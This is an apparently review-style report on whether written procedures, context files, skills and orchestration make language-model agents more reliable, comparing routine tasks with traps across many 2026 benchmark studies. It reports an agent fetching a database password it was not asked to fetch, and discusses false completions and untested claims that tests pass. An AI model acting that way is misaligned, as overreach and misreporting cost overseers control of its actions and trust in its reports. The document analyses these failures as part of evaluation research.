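# Do explicit reasoning procedures make language-model agents more reliable on routine tasks, or only at traps?

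## What are procedures, routine tasks and traps, and what does it mean for an agent to be reliable?

A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, change bookings and search the web. Developers often also give the agent a written procedure, which might tell it to plan first, check who may authorize an action, and verify the result before reporting that the work is done. Whether the procedure changes what the agent does may depend on the task. An agent that already reads its error messages and corrects itself may gain nothing from a procedure on ordinary work, but it may gain a good deal when the obvious next step is a mistake that produces no error message.

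### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model returns a message for the user instead. This basic loop doesn't check that message against the files, so a turn can end with "I added the diagram" when no diagram exists.

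The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. In Codex, it also supplies instructions about which folders the model may write to and when to ask for permission, and it condenses the conversation when the text grows too long. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The effect of a procedure also depends on both. Codex already gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, so an instruction to plan first may add less there than in a bare control loop.

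### Procedures, and two things that look like them

In this report, a procedure is an explicit sequence of reasoning or checking steps that a developer gives an agent to use during a task. "List the files you will change, change them, run the tests, then report" is a procedure. It contains no facts about the specific work, so its wording would be the same for a payroll system and a video game.

Domain knowledge is often written as numbered steps too, but it helps because it gives the agent information it lacked. Microsoft (2026) tested an agent on upgrades of SharePoint Framework projects, then told it to use an existing command-line tool that works out the changes for each version. The number of correct configuration settings rose from 38 to 83 out of 85. This gain came from telling the agent which tool to use, so it is not evidence that agents need to be more methodical.

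A bare rule, such as "New libraries need approval from the platform team", states only a limit and leaves the agent to work out when it applies and what to do when it does.

Real instruction files mix procedures, rules and information. "Before installing anything, look it up in the approved list, and stop if it is missing" combines a checking step, a rule and a pointer to information. If a researcher adds that sentence and the agent does better, the improvement may come from the procedure, or it may come from the agent learning that an approved list exists. To isolate the effect of the procedure, the researcher has to give a comparison group the same facts and rule without the steps.

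Developers commonly put such text in context files or skills. A context file is a file in a code repository, such as AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how to work there. OpenAI describes it as repository-level instructions that apply before the agent starts. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Guidance from the US Department of Energy puts shared rules in AGENTS.md and detailed workflows in skills, which load on demand. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) requires a skill to have an activation condition that depends on the agent's current state and goal, which excludes standing instructions in the prompt. Loading skills on demand saves space in the prompt, but an agent may never load the skill it needs.

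Neither container guarantees that the agent follows the procedure inside it. An advisory procedure is text in the prompt, and the agent may skip or reorder its steps. In an enforced procedure, software controls the order and gives the agent the next step only after the agent reports the last. Many arrangements fall in between. For example, a hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as the arrival of every user request. It can guarantee that a reminder reaches the model, but not that the model acts on it. Even under full enforcement, the agent can report a step it hasn't done, so the software controls only the order of the reports unless it also inspects the files or the database.

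Developers have prescribed reasoning steps for about as long as language-model agents have existed. Chain-of-thought prompting, from 2022, had models write out intermediate steps before answering. ReAct interleaved such reasoning with tool calls, Plan-and-Solve had the model make a plan and then carry it out, and Reflexion had the agent write down what went wrong in a failed attempt and try again with the note in its prompt. Developers have since trained models to reason before they act without being told to, and the Codex harness that Bolin describes passes the model's reasoning back to it along with the tool results. An instruction to think step by step tells such a model to do what it already does, so gains from the earlier period are weak evidence about current agents.

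### One task in two forms

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a charting library to a sales dashboard, and no rule forbids this. The agent picks a library, installs it, writes the chart and builds the application. If the version is incompatible, the installation prints an error. If the agent has misspelled an import, the build fails. The agent reads the error message, fixes the fault and continues. This task is routine, meaning that the obvious reading of the request is the right one and the agent's errors usually show up in its own tool results. A routine task can still be hard, such as a long migration between two frameworks that most agents fail to complete.

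Now suppose that the company requires approval for every new library, and the person asking for the chart tells the agent to skip approval because the library is small and the matter is urgent. The programming is no harder, and if the agent does what it did before, every tool result will be the same. The installation succeeds, the build passes and the chart appears. But the work is wrong, at least if the person asking has no power to waive the rule. A task like this is a trap, meaning that the obvious next step is wrong and nothing in the normal flow of work signals it. The example adapts a task from an experiment at the software company PagerDuty, reported in *Evidence Over Anecdotes* (Martinelli Benedetti, 2026).

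Whether a task is routine or a trap depends as much on the agent's tools as on the task itself. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline under a written policy. The tools enforce some of the rules, so an agent that charges a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error. Other rules exist only in the policy text. For example, the number of bags a passenger may check for free depends on membership and cabin class, but the agent enters the number of paid bags itself, and the booking tool doesn't check it. An agent can recover from the bad payment method in the ordinary course of work, but the wrong baggage count goes through. By the same reasoning, a company could turn the charting trap back into a routine task by having the installer refuse unapproved packages. When someone proposes a procedure to remedy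 a trap, an error message may work instead.

The charting trap is also an authority conflict, a situation where two sources give incompatible instructions or a request exceeds what its author may permit. Harnesses provide some ranking of instructions. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates its weight, from system (highest) to developer, user and assistant. But Bolin also describes standing instructions that Codex gathers from several sources and inserts under the user role. An approval rule inserted this way has the same role as a user's request to ignore it, so the ranking doesn't determine which one the agent should follow.

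An agent can also exceed its authority when no instructions conflict. Overreach is an action beyond what the agent was authorized to do, taken in pursuit of a legitimate task. *98.7% adoption was the easy part* (Reddy, 2026) describes a case at PagerDuty in which an engineer was using Claude, Anthropic's model, to set up a database connection. The first credentials lacked the right privileges, so the agent fetched the database password without being asked. The engineer was watching every step and nothing bad happened, but he then asked his colleagues what the agent would do with no one watching.

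### What counts as reliable

Reliability here has three parts: how often the agent succeeds, how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the same task, and whether it avoids causing harm or misreporting outcomes. A procedure could improve any one of these without affecting the others.

The success rate, the most familiar measure, by itself gives little information about how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. When every attempt has the same chance p of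 success, independently of the rest, pass^k is p to the power k. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time then has about a 66% chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts, and one that succeeds 98% of the time has about an 85% chance. The difference between the two agents grows from three percentage points on a single attempt to about nineteen over eight attempts.

Tasks differ in difficulty, however, so pass^k also depends on how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. Compare two agents that both succeed on 95% of attempts. One has a 5% chance of failing on every task, while the other always succeeds on 95 tasks in a hundred and always fails on the remaining five. For k = 8, the first scores 66% and the second 95%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result: when attempts share some hidden source of variation, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate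 raised to the power k. The effect was large in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which ran 507 simulated business tasks twenty times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved almost no task all twenty times, but it did so on 47.53% of them. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, was only nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.37%, but solved just 17.60% of the tasks every time.

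This matters for the question about procedures because failures at traps may well look like the second agent's. If an agent always takes the obvious step and that step is wrong, it will fail every time, and more attempts will not help. Random slips on routine work look like the first agent's failures. A procedure that prevents one kind of failure may not prevent the other.

Definitions of consistency differ on how to treat a task that an agent always fails. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) equates reliability with reproducible success, so such a task counts against the agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy, so an agent that fails a task in every run is perfectly consistent on it. Their measure suits engineers who want to predict behaviour, but an agent that falls into the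 same trap every day would score very well on it.

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as four properties: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, even as capability grew. They deliberately leave safety out of the overall average. Their safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a high-severity violation weighs 1 and a low-severity one 0.25. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Few people would consider the two equally safe, which is a good reason to report harm separately.

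This section uses two terms for misreporting. A false completion is a claim that a task is done when the state of the environment shows that it is not. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An ungrounded answer is a correct answer given without carrying out the steps that were supposed to establish it, as when an agent reports that the tests pass without having run them and happens to be right. Graders who look only at the final state will miss this. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own scoring, since an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy but can still get full marks. Grading the steps instead creates the opposite problem, because an agent with a written procedure will tend to score well merely for performing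 the steps.

How much reliability matters depends on whether someone is there to catch failures. Unattended operation means that no person reviews the agent's steps or answers its questions before its actions take effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

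### Two answers and how to tell them apart

Procedures may help on all kinds of work. Agents skip steps and lose track of requirements on routine tasks as well as at traps, so a method that makes them plan and check should make them more reliable on both, perhaps more so at traps. Alternatively, capable agents may already plan and check as much as routine work requires, and tool results may reveal most of what they miss. If so, a procedure is worth the extra work only where it makes the agent ask a question that nothing else in the task would prompt.

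If procedures help in general, a capable model with all the relevant facts should do measurably better on routine tasks when it also has the procedure. If they help only at traps, the procedure should make no measurable difference on routine tasks but a clear one when the same task contains a trap. The best test would run both forms of each task, with and without the procedure, keeping the model, the harness and the information fixed. It would also try several wordings, because Rabanser and colleagues found that some models are quite sensitive to paraphrase.

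A null result is a comparison that finds no difference distinguishable from chance, which does not prove that the difference is zero. With fifty tasks, one attempt per task in each condition and a success rate around 95%, the margin of error on the difference is eight or nine points. An improvement from 95% to 98% would be too small to detect reliably, although it would raise the chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts by nineteen points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many publications report only single-attempt success, too often from a single run. A null result from such a design is compatible both with procedures helping on routine tasks and with their helping only at traps. A null result from many repeated runs, with a narrow margin of error and room left for improvement, would be strong evidence against the view that procedures help everywhere.

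## Do procedures raise success on ordinary tasks when the model is already capable?

On ordinary coding tasks, a planning procedure nearly doubled the success rate of one small model and made no measurable difference to the success of three larger ones. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could switch planning on and off while keeping the tools, the control loop and the handling of long conversations the same. Switching planning on adds instructions for keeping a plan to the system prompt, a reminder to write one before the agent's first action, and a dedicated tool for recording and revising it. The harness also then shows the model the current plan at every later step.

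The study tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on two benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real issues from public Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its change to the code passes the tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that the agent completes from a command line. The study covers 176 settings, but most vary how the harness shortens long conversations. Only eight have planning switched off, one for each model on each benchmark.

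| Model | Benchmark | Success with planning | Success without | Cost per task with planning | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-Bench Verified | 25.2% | 13.6% | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-Bench Verified | 44.0% | 46.6% | $0.34 | $0.25 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8% | 67.8% | $2.33 | $3.31 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | SWE-Bench Verified | 68.6% | 69.0% | $3.14 | $4.65 |
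| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 13.5% | 9.0% | $0.14 | $0.08 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.28 | $0.38 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.9% | 46.1% | $2.43 | $2.52 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.1% | 39.3% | $2.22 | $3.71 |

Planning raised the smallest model's success on SWE-Bench Verified by 11.6 points, the only statistically significant difference in success. On Terminal-Bench, that model solved four more of the 89 tasks with planning. Planning did not raise success in any of the six comparisons for the three larger models, and on SWE-Bench Verified it lowered their success by an average of 1.7 points. If each run counts as an independent sample, the margin of error on that average is about 3.5 points, so a true gain of more than about two points is unlikely. These agents had plenty of room to improve, since even the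 best of them failed almost a third of the tasks.

For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost per task on SWE-Bench Verified by about 30%. It also cut Mistral's cost on Terminal-Bench by about 40%. A developer might well use planning for the savings alone.

However, the system prompt in both conditions includes a short workflow in which the agent explores the files, reads a file before changing it, runs suitable tests, and reports what it changed and how it checked the change. The experiment therefore measures only what a persistent plan adds to an agent that already has some procedure. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the results can't show whether planning made repeated attempts more consistent. None of the four models was among the most capable available in 2026, although the trend across model sizes gives little reason to expect a larger gain from a stronger model.

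### Agents followed the instructions and still did no better

A null result is informative here because the agents did not simply ignore the text. Fan and colleagues had a language model label each step of a run as locating the fault, reproducing it, fixing it or checking the fix. Without planning, the median run of the smallest Nemotron on SWE-Bench Verified lasted five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited any file. With planning, the median rose to 40 turns and only 27.8% of runs ended without an edit. The procedure helped this model by keeping it working long enough to attempt a fix.

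The two strongest models rarely had this problem, with only about 2% of their runs ending without an edit, whether or not they planned. Planning shortened their runs from a median of 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly because they did less checking after making a change. Fan and colleagues call the lost checks redundant. The success rates are consistent with that, but they fell by ten tasks in 500 for one model and two in 500 for the other, so planning may have caused a small real loss.

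Context files changed behaviour in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of harness and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They used 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Lite, a smaller benchmark similar to SWE-Bench Verified. The repositories in SWE-Bench Lite have no context files, so they also built CTXBENCH, which has 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written them. Each agent did the tasks once without a context file and once with a file its own model had generated beforehand. On CTXBENCH, it also did them once with the developers' file.

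| Context file | Tasks | Change in success | p-value | Extra steps per task | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | SWE-Bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Written by the model | CTXBENCH | −2 points | 0.37 | 3.9 | 23% |
| Written by developers | CTXBENCH | +2.4 points | 0.21 | 3.3 | about 19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the context file had no effect, so none of these three changes can be distinguished from chance. Developers' files beat model-written ones by about four points (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence because it is one of four comparisons. The developers' files helped every agent except Claude Code. Their advantage may come from information about the project that a model can't get from the code.

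With a context file, the agents ran more tests and searched and read more files. They also used the tools recommended in the file. They called the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and less than once per hundred tasks when it didn't. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens, the text it generates for itself before acting. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the added instructions make the task harder. A simpler reading is that the agent had more instructions to carry out.

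So planning made strong models check less, context files made them check more, and success changed very little in either case. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but both suggest that capable agents already check about as much as is useful on these tasks. If an agent has read the failing test, fixed the bug and seen the test pass, running more tests will usually confirm what it already knows. When it can't fix a bug, it has probably misunderstood the code, and a written reminder to test doesn't correct that misunderstanding.

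Skills for software work seem to follow the same pattern. According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), skills produced limited gains on SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of skills in code repositories, and some losses where a skill conflicted with the project.

### Planning on short questions

Planning might matter differently on short tasks than it does for a coding agent, which has dozens of turns to organise its work. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) is the most systematic test on short tasks. Liu tested all 32 on/off combinations of five components that developers commonly add to an agent: an instruction to plan, a set of tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and an instruction to reflect after each observation. He ran each combination on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, using 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require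 combining facts from several articles, and 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K.

On HotpotQA, an answer scores between 0 and 1 according to how many words it shares with the reference answer. Over ten repetitions, this small model averaged 0.177 with all five components, worse than the 0.233 it averaged with tools alone (p = 0.023).

To divide the credit among the five components, Liu calculated their Shapley values, a measure from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of planning, for example, is the average change in score when planning is added, taken over all 120 orders in which the components can be added one at a time to a bare model. This average covers all 16 combinations of the other four components. A component may help in one combination and hurt in another, which a test in a single combination would miss.

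Planning lowered scores on average, with a Shapley value of −0.029 on HotpotQA (95% confidence interval −0.055 to −0.003) and −0.057 on GSM8K. Tools raised them, with values of +0.177 on HotpotQA and +0.194 on GSM8K. Planning lowered the HotpotQA score in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

That result is weaker evidence of harm from planning than it appears. The calculation uses only one run of each of the 32 combinations, and half the comparisons involve agents without tools. In Liu's setup, the tool instructions include the command for submitting an answer, so those agents score close to zero whatever else they have. Over ten repetitions, adding planning to an agent with tools changed its score from 0.233 to 0.222, a difference well within chance (p = 0.365). The results support the claim that planning didn't help this model on these questions, but not that planning by itself makes a working agent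 worse.

Other written steps did help it on mathematics. On GSM8K, adding the reasoning format and the reflection instruction to tools raised its accuracy from 22% to 43%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also gained on HotpotQA when Liu added reflection to tools, from 0.369 to 0.441. Adding planning raised its score less, to 0.399. Each of these results comes from a single run.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable commercial model, the differences nearly disappeared. Liu reports that scores ranged only from 0.395 to 0.398, a spread of about 0.25 percentage points, as the number of components went from one to five. Tools alone scored 0.396 and the full set 0.398. This is the clearest example in his study of extra instructions neither helping nor hurting a capable model, but it rests on eight combinations, 100 questions and one run. Liu also reports that adding memory to one combination of components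 lowered the score by 5%, which is too large a drop for that range. The range may cover only the best combination of each size.

The tasks also limit how much planning could help. Liu allowed at most four steps per question, which leaves little to plan. Llama-3.1 is a 2024 model, so the Haiku result is better evidence about current agents, even though there is more data on Llama.

### More documentation, and a null result that leaves a lot open

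A longer document might help where a short instruction to plan does not. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 180 runs in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 computer-security exercises. The experimenters kept the agent's tools the same and varied only the written guidance, using four levels that ranged from bare tool descriptions of 591 tokens to a collection of 36,001 tokens. The agent attempted each exercise three times at each level.

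From the least documentation to the most, the agent completed 35, 37, 38 and 39 of 45 runs, an increase of 8.9 points from 77.8% to 86.7%. A test for any difference among the four levels gives p = 0.71, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 71% of such experiments.

Chacko and colleagues write in their abstract that the benefit of skills "collapses" in this domain, which is stronger than their data support. The success rate rises at every level, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the extremes runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. That interval includes the average gain of 16.2 points that an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, found across many domains. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the calculation treats the 45 runs at each level as independent when they come from only 15 exercises. Without guidance, the agent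 already succeeded in more than three quarters of the runs, which left limited room for improvement. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the limited room, and in the body of the paper they claim only that they couldn't distinguish an effect from noise.

The documents also mixed procedures with technical facts, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that the procedures caused it. The larger coding experiments are better evidence that procedures help little with routine work. This experiment mainly adds that sixty times as much documentation produced no gain large enough to detect in 180 runs.

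### Software that runs the procedure for the agent

All of these procedures were at least partly advisory, but software can enforce the order of the steps. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in simulated customer service. Its procedures are flowcharts for booking travel (14 stages), supporting Zoom users (14 stages) and processing insurance claims (55 stages). In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the entire flowchart in its prompt and managed its own progress. In the other, the orchestration framework LangGraph tracked the current stage and gave the same model only that stage's instructions. Where the flowchart branched, LangGraph made an extra call to the model to choose the next stage.

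Each condition had 200 conversations per procedure, with another copy of Claude playing the customer and a third grading the result from 1 to 5. A task-success score of 3 or below counted as a failure. The orchestrated agent failed in 24% of travel, 9% of Zoom and 17% of insurance conversations. The agent with the flowchart in its prompt failed in 11.5%, 0.5% and 5%, respectively.

Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade all 1,200 conversations because a Claude grader might give higher scores to text that Claude wrote freely than to text that followed a template. The prompt condition scored significantly higher in 11 of 15 comparisons, and orchestration in none. The prompt condition's apparent advantage in naturalness largely disappeared, but its advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency remained.

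Both conditions used the procedure, so the experiment can't show whether having one helps. The graders also couldn't easily have compared agents with and without a procedure, because they judged task success by whether the agent followed the procedure to one of its end points. The experiment does show that this kind of orchestration made a capable model worse at following a procedure it could have read for itself.

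The reason is less certain. Dennis and colleagues argue that giving the model one stage at a time breaks up its reasoning and that wrong choices at the branches send conversations off course. But their orchestrated agent differed in two ways, since software controlled the order of the stages and the model couldn't see the rest of the flowchart. An agent that could see the whole flowchart while software controlled the order might have done better. One of their examples is also unconvincing. In a conversation about a trip to Spain for four, the agent took a €2,600 budget as the total when the customer meant it per person, and they blame orchestration for the mistake. But in the printed conversation, the customer hadn't yet said the budget was per person, so orchestration couldn't have made the agent lose that information.

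Putting the procedure in the prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation because the model had to process the whole flowchart at every turn, but it required fewer calls (10.0 per insurance conversation, compared with 17.3). The agents had no databases or other systems to act on, and the scoring did not test whether delivering steps one at a time prevents false completions.

Comparisons of whole harnesses point the same way, though they are even weaker evidence about any one procedure. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two commercial harnesses with METR's default ones. Neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 appeared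 to outperform the default. The harnesses differ in tools, prompts and much else, so a weakness elsewhere in a harness could mask the benefit of a useful procedure. Still, the result is evidence against the view that elaborate harnesses get far more out of capable models on well-defined tasks.

### Fast feedback and clear requests

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent found out quickly when it had gone wrong. The coding agents could run programs and tests. Fan and colleagues' harness also checked each edited Python file and returned any syntax errors or undefined names with the result of the edit, so an agent that forgot to check its work still learned of some errors. The security tools returned structured results that showed the agent within seconds whether an attempt had worked. Chacko and colleagues suggest that this feedback served much of the purpose of written guidance. The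 customer-service agents had no tools, but customers complained when an answer missed the point.

The agents also mostly had clear instructions, partly because of how researchers built the tests. When Gloaguen and colleagues collected issues for CTXBENCH, they found many of the original descriptions too vague to test, and some were blank. They had a model rewrite each one to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification, then checked the results by hand. Real issues don't usually get this treatment. It was a sensible way to make a fair benchmark, but it removed the cases where a step such as "state what the user wants and ask if it is unclear" could have helped.

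The coding benchmarks also scored agents only on whether their code passed the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents obeyed the context files, for instance by using the developers' preferred package manager, but an agent that used a different one and fixed the bug received the same score. An agent that skipped a required approval would also have scored as well as one that asked for it, if the code worked. A procedure could therefore have prevented every such violation and still shown no effect on these benchmarks.

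## When do procedures raise success on ordinary work?

Written guidance raised agents' success by an average of 16.2 points in the first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks such as comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings or scheduling factory machines. The tasks are difficult because the work is specialised, and they contain no planted misleading requests. The size of the gain therefore suggests that procedures help with more than traps.

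Seven combinations of model and harness attempted 84 tasks with no skills, with curated skills that people had written for that kind of task, and with skills that the model wrote for itself. Before starting a task in the self-written condition, the agent was prompted to write down the procedural knowledge it would need. Automated tests scored 7,308 runs.

The latest version, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses newer models and a revised set of tasks, and its average gain is almost the same.

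| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Success without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Success with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Gain in software engineering | 4.5 points | 11.6 points |
| Domain with the largest gain | Healthcare, 51.9 points | Natural science, 28.8 points |
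| Tasks that went worse with skills | 16 | 13 |
| Change with self-written skills | −1.3 points on average | −8.1 to −11.5 points |

The healthcare figure comes from only two tasks, as the critique *SkillsBench Review* points out, and the latest version has no healthcare category. The rise in software engineering doesn't show that skills have become more useful to programmers, because the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found that the two sets share only 79, some of which have new instructions or skills.

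All 18 combinations in the latest version did better with skills, including the strongest. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 46.8% to 66.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained only 4.1 points. By contrast, the planning instructions that Fan and colleagues tested helped only the smallest model. Strong models can also lack specialised knowledge, and they may be better than weaker models at using it when they get it.

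The losses on individual tasks are less certain than the gains. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to skills that prescribe a complicated method where a simple one would do. But each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest loss, 7.4 points, is a difference of four runs, which could easily be due to chance.

A developer should also expect a gain of less than 16 points on a task picked at random. The reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The organisers chose skills from the top quarter by quality. These averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for skills in public collections. The benchmark shows that large gains are possible on work without planted traps, but not how common they are.

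### What the skills contained

On the task about hedge funds' filings, no agent succeeded without skills, and 68.5% of runs succeeded with them. The skill explained where to find the filings, how their tables are laid out and how to compare quarters. According to *SkillsBench Review*, the skill also included a script whose documentation used the same two quarters as the task.

Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points. The useful skills contained ready-made scripts with suitable settings, the right data source and its quirks, the exact file format the tests checked, or a mathematical property that a correct answer must have. Their descriptions were also specific enough for the agent to recognise the skills as relevant. Almost none of this content would help with an unrelated task, so most of it is domain knowledge.

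Many of these tasks also differ from routine work in the strict sense, because the agent's tool results don't reveal its errors. In one run, an agent had to calculate an earthquake's distance from the nearest edge of a tectonic plate. It used the correct formula with the wrong coordinates for the plate boundary and got 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km, an error that none of its tools would have flagged. Li and colleagues classify about 90% of the failures in runs without skills as verification failures and only 2% as timeouts, which suggests that the agents usually finished and submitted a wrong answer. An agent that doesn't know a convention can miss its own error, just as it can when it falls into a trap. Part of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come from preventing unnoticed errors, even though nobody designed them as traps.

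### Steps the model wrote for itself

The benefit of a skill seems to depend on what its steps contain, since skills that the models wrote themselves did not help on average. In the first version of the benchmark, the five combinations tested with self-written skills averaged 1.3 points below their scores without skills. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. Li and colleagues found that the models often wrote vague procedures, such as advice to use a common data library without naming the functions to call.

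The latest version reports larger losses, but they are weaker evidence about the value of steps. One session of the agent wrote the skills, and a fresh session then worked on the task with access to them. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the solving agent never opened the skills. If those runs are typical, something in the set-up other than the skills' advice must account for much of the 11-point loss on those harnesses. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the skill sometimes displaced work on the task.

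One of their examples of bad advice is also weaker than it seems. A self-written skill specified that a 3D scan used millimetres, and two runs that followed it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Ten days later, the organisers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

The result from the first version is more informative, and it suggests that writing out steps doesn't by itself make a capable model better at specialised work. One objection is that a model's own steps may only restate what it would have done anyway, while an expert might write better steps.

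Models write useful skills once they have done the work. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), a teacher model attempted a set of tasks, and the researchers compiled skills from its verified runs for other models to use on the same tasks. Success rose in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points, and the models also became more consistent across repeated attempts. Most of the gain came from tasks the teacher had solved, with little or none on the rest. A successful run provides information about which commands work and which data to trust, which a model lacks when it writes the steps in advance.

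### Steadier work or missing knowledge?

By contrast, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Agent Skills* that skills work mainly by keeping the agent on a reliable course, and only rarely by supplying facts.

The researchers collected successful and failed runs of each task and had a model turn them into both a skill and a "workflow memory", a cleaned-up record of what the agent had done. Agents then attempted the task with no help, with the record, or with the skill. A language-model judge compared 528 matched sets of these three runs and labelled how the skill had affected the agent. It chose "procedural anchor" in 65.7% of cases, meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable procedure, ordering, checklist, sequence of tools or plan for checking. It chose "knowledge injection" in 4.5%, meaning that the skill supplied concrete domain knowledge the agent lacked. The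 other labels covered warnings about pitfalls, skills with no meaningful use and skills that misled the agent.

On one reading, this is good evidence that procedures help with ordinary work. The agents already had the knowledge, and using a skill made them apply it more consistently. The kinds of failure that became rarer fit this reading. Failures caused by the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without help to 0.2% with a skill, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%.

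But the steps could also have helped because of the information in them. The researchers built each skill from runs of the same task they tested it on. A sequence of commands that has already worked in an environment is information about that environment, but the judge would call it an anchor. The judge would also call the pointer to an upgrade tool in Microsoft's SharePoint test an anchor, so the two labels don't separate a general method from specific knowledge written as a method.

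The 65.7% also measures how agents used the skills, not how often they needed them. In the labelled runs, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill and 59.1% with no help. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on that 2.8-point difference is about six points. Many of the agents that followed a skill to a correct answer would presumably have reached it without the skill.

Other results from Jiang and colleagues are better evidence than the labels because they keep the form of the guidance similar and change its content. Skills built from five successful runs raised success in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by 11 to 29 points, while skills built from five failed runs lowered it in all six, by 2 to 11 points. When the runs were mixed, the effect depended on whether the skill's author had information about which ones had succeeded. With three successes and two failures,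 Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 74.6% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 if the author had this information and 40.0% if it didn't, compared with 50.0% without any skill.

They also tested guidance with much less information on 26 Terminal-Bench tasks. The success rate was 47.7% with a short plan derived only from the task's instructions, 59.2% with a template that told the agent to test first, and 79.2% with a full skill. These figures match the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded 50.0% of the time without help, so the short plan did no better than no guidance. The template may have helped somewhat, but its author had drawn it from earlier runs of the tasks.

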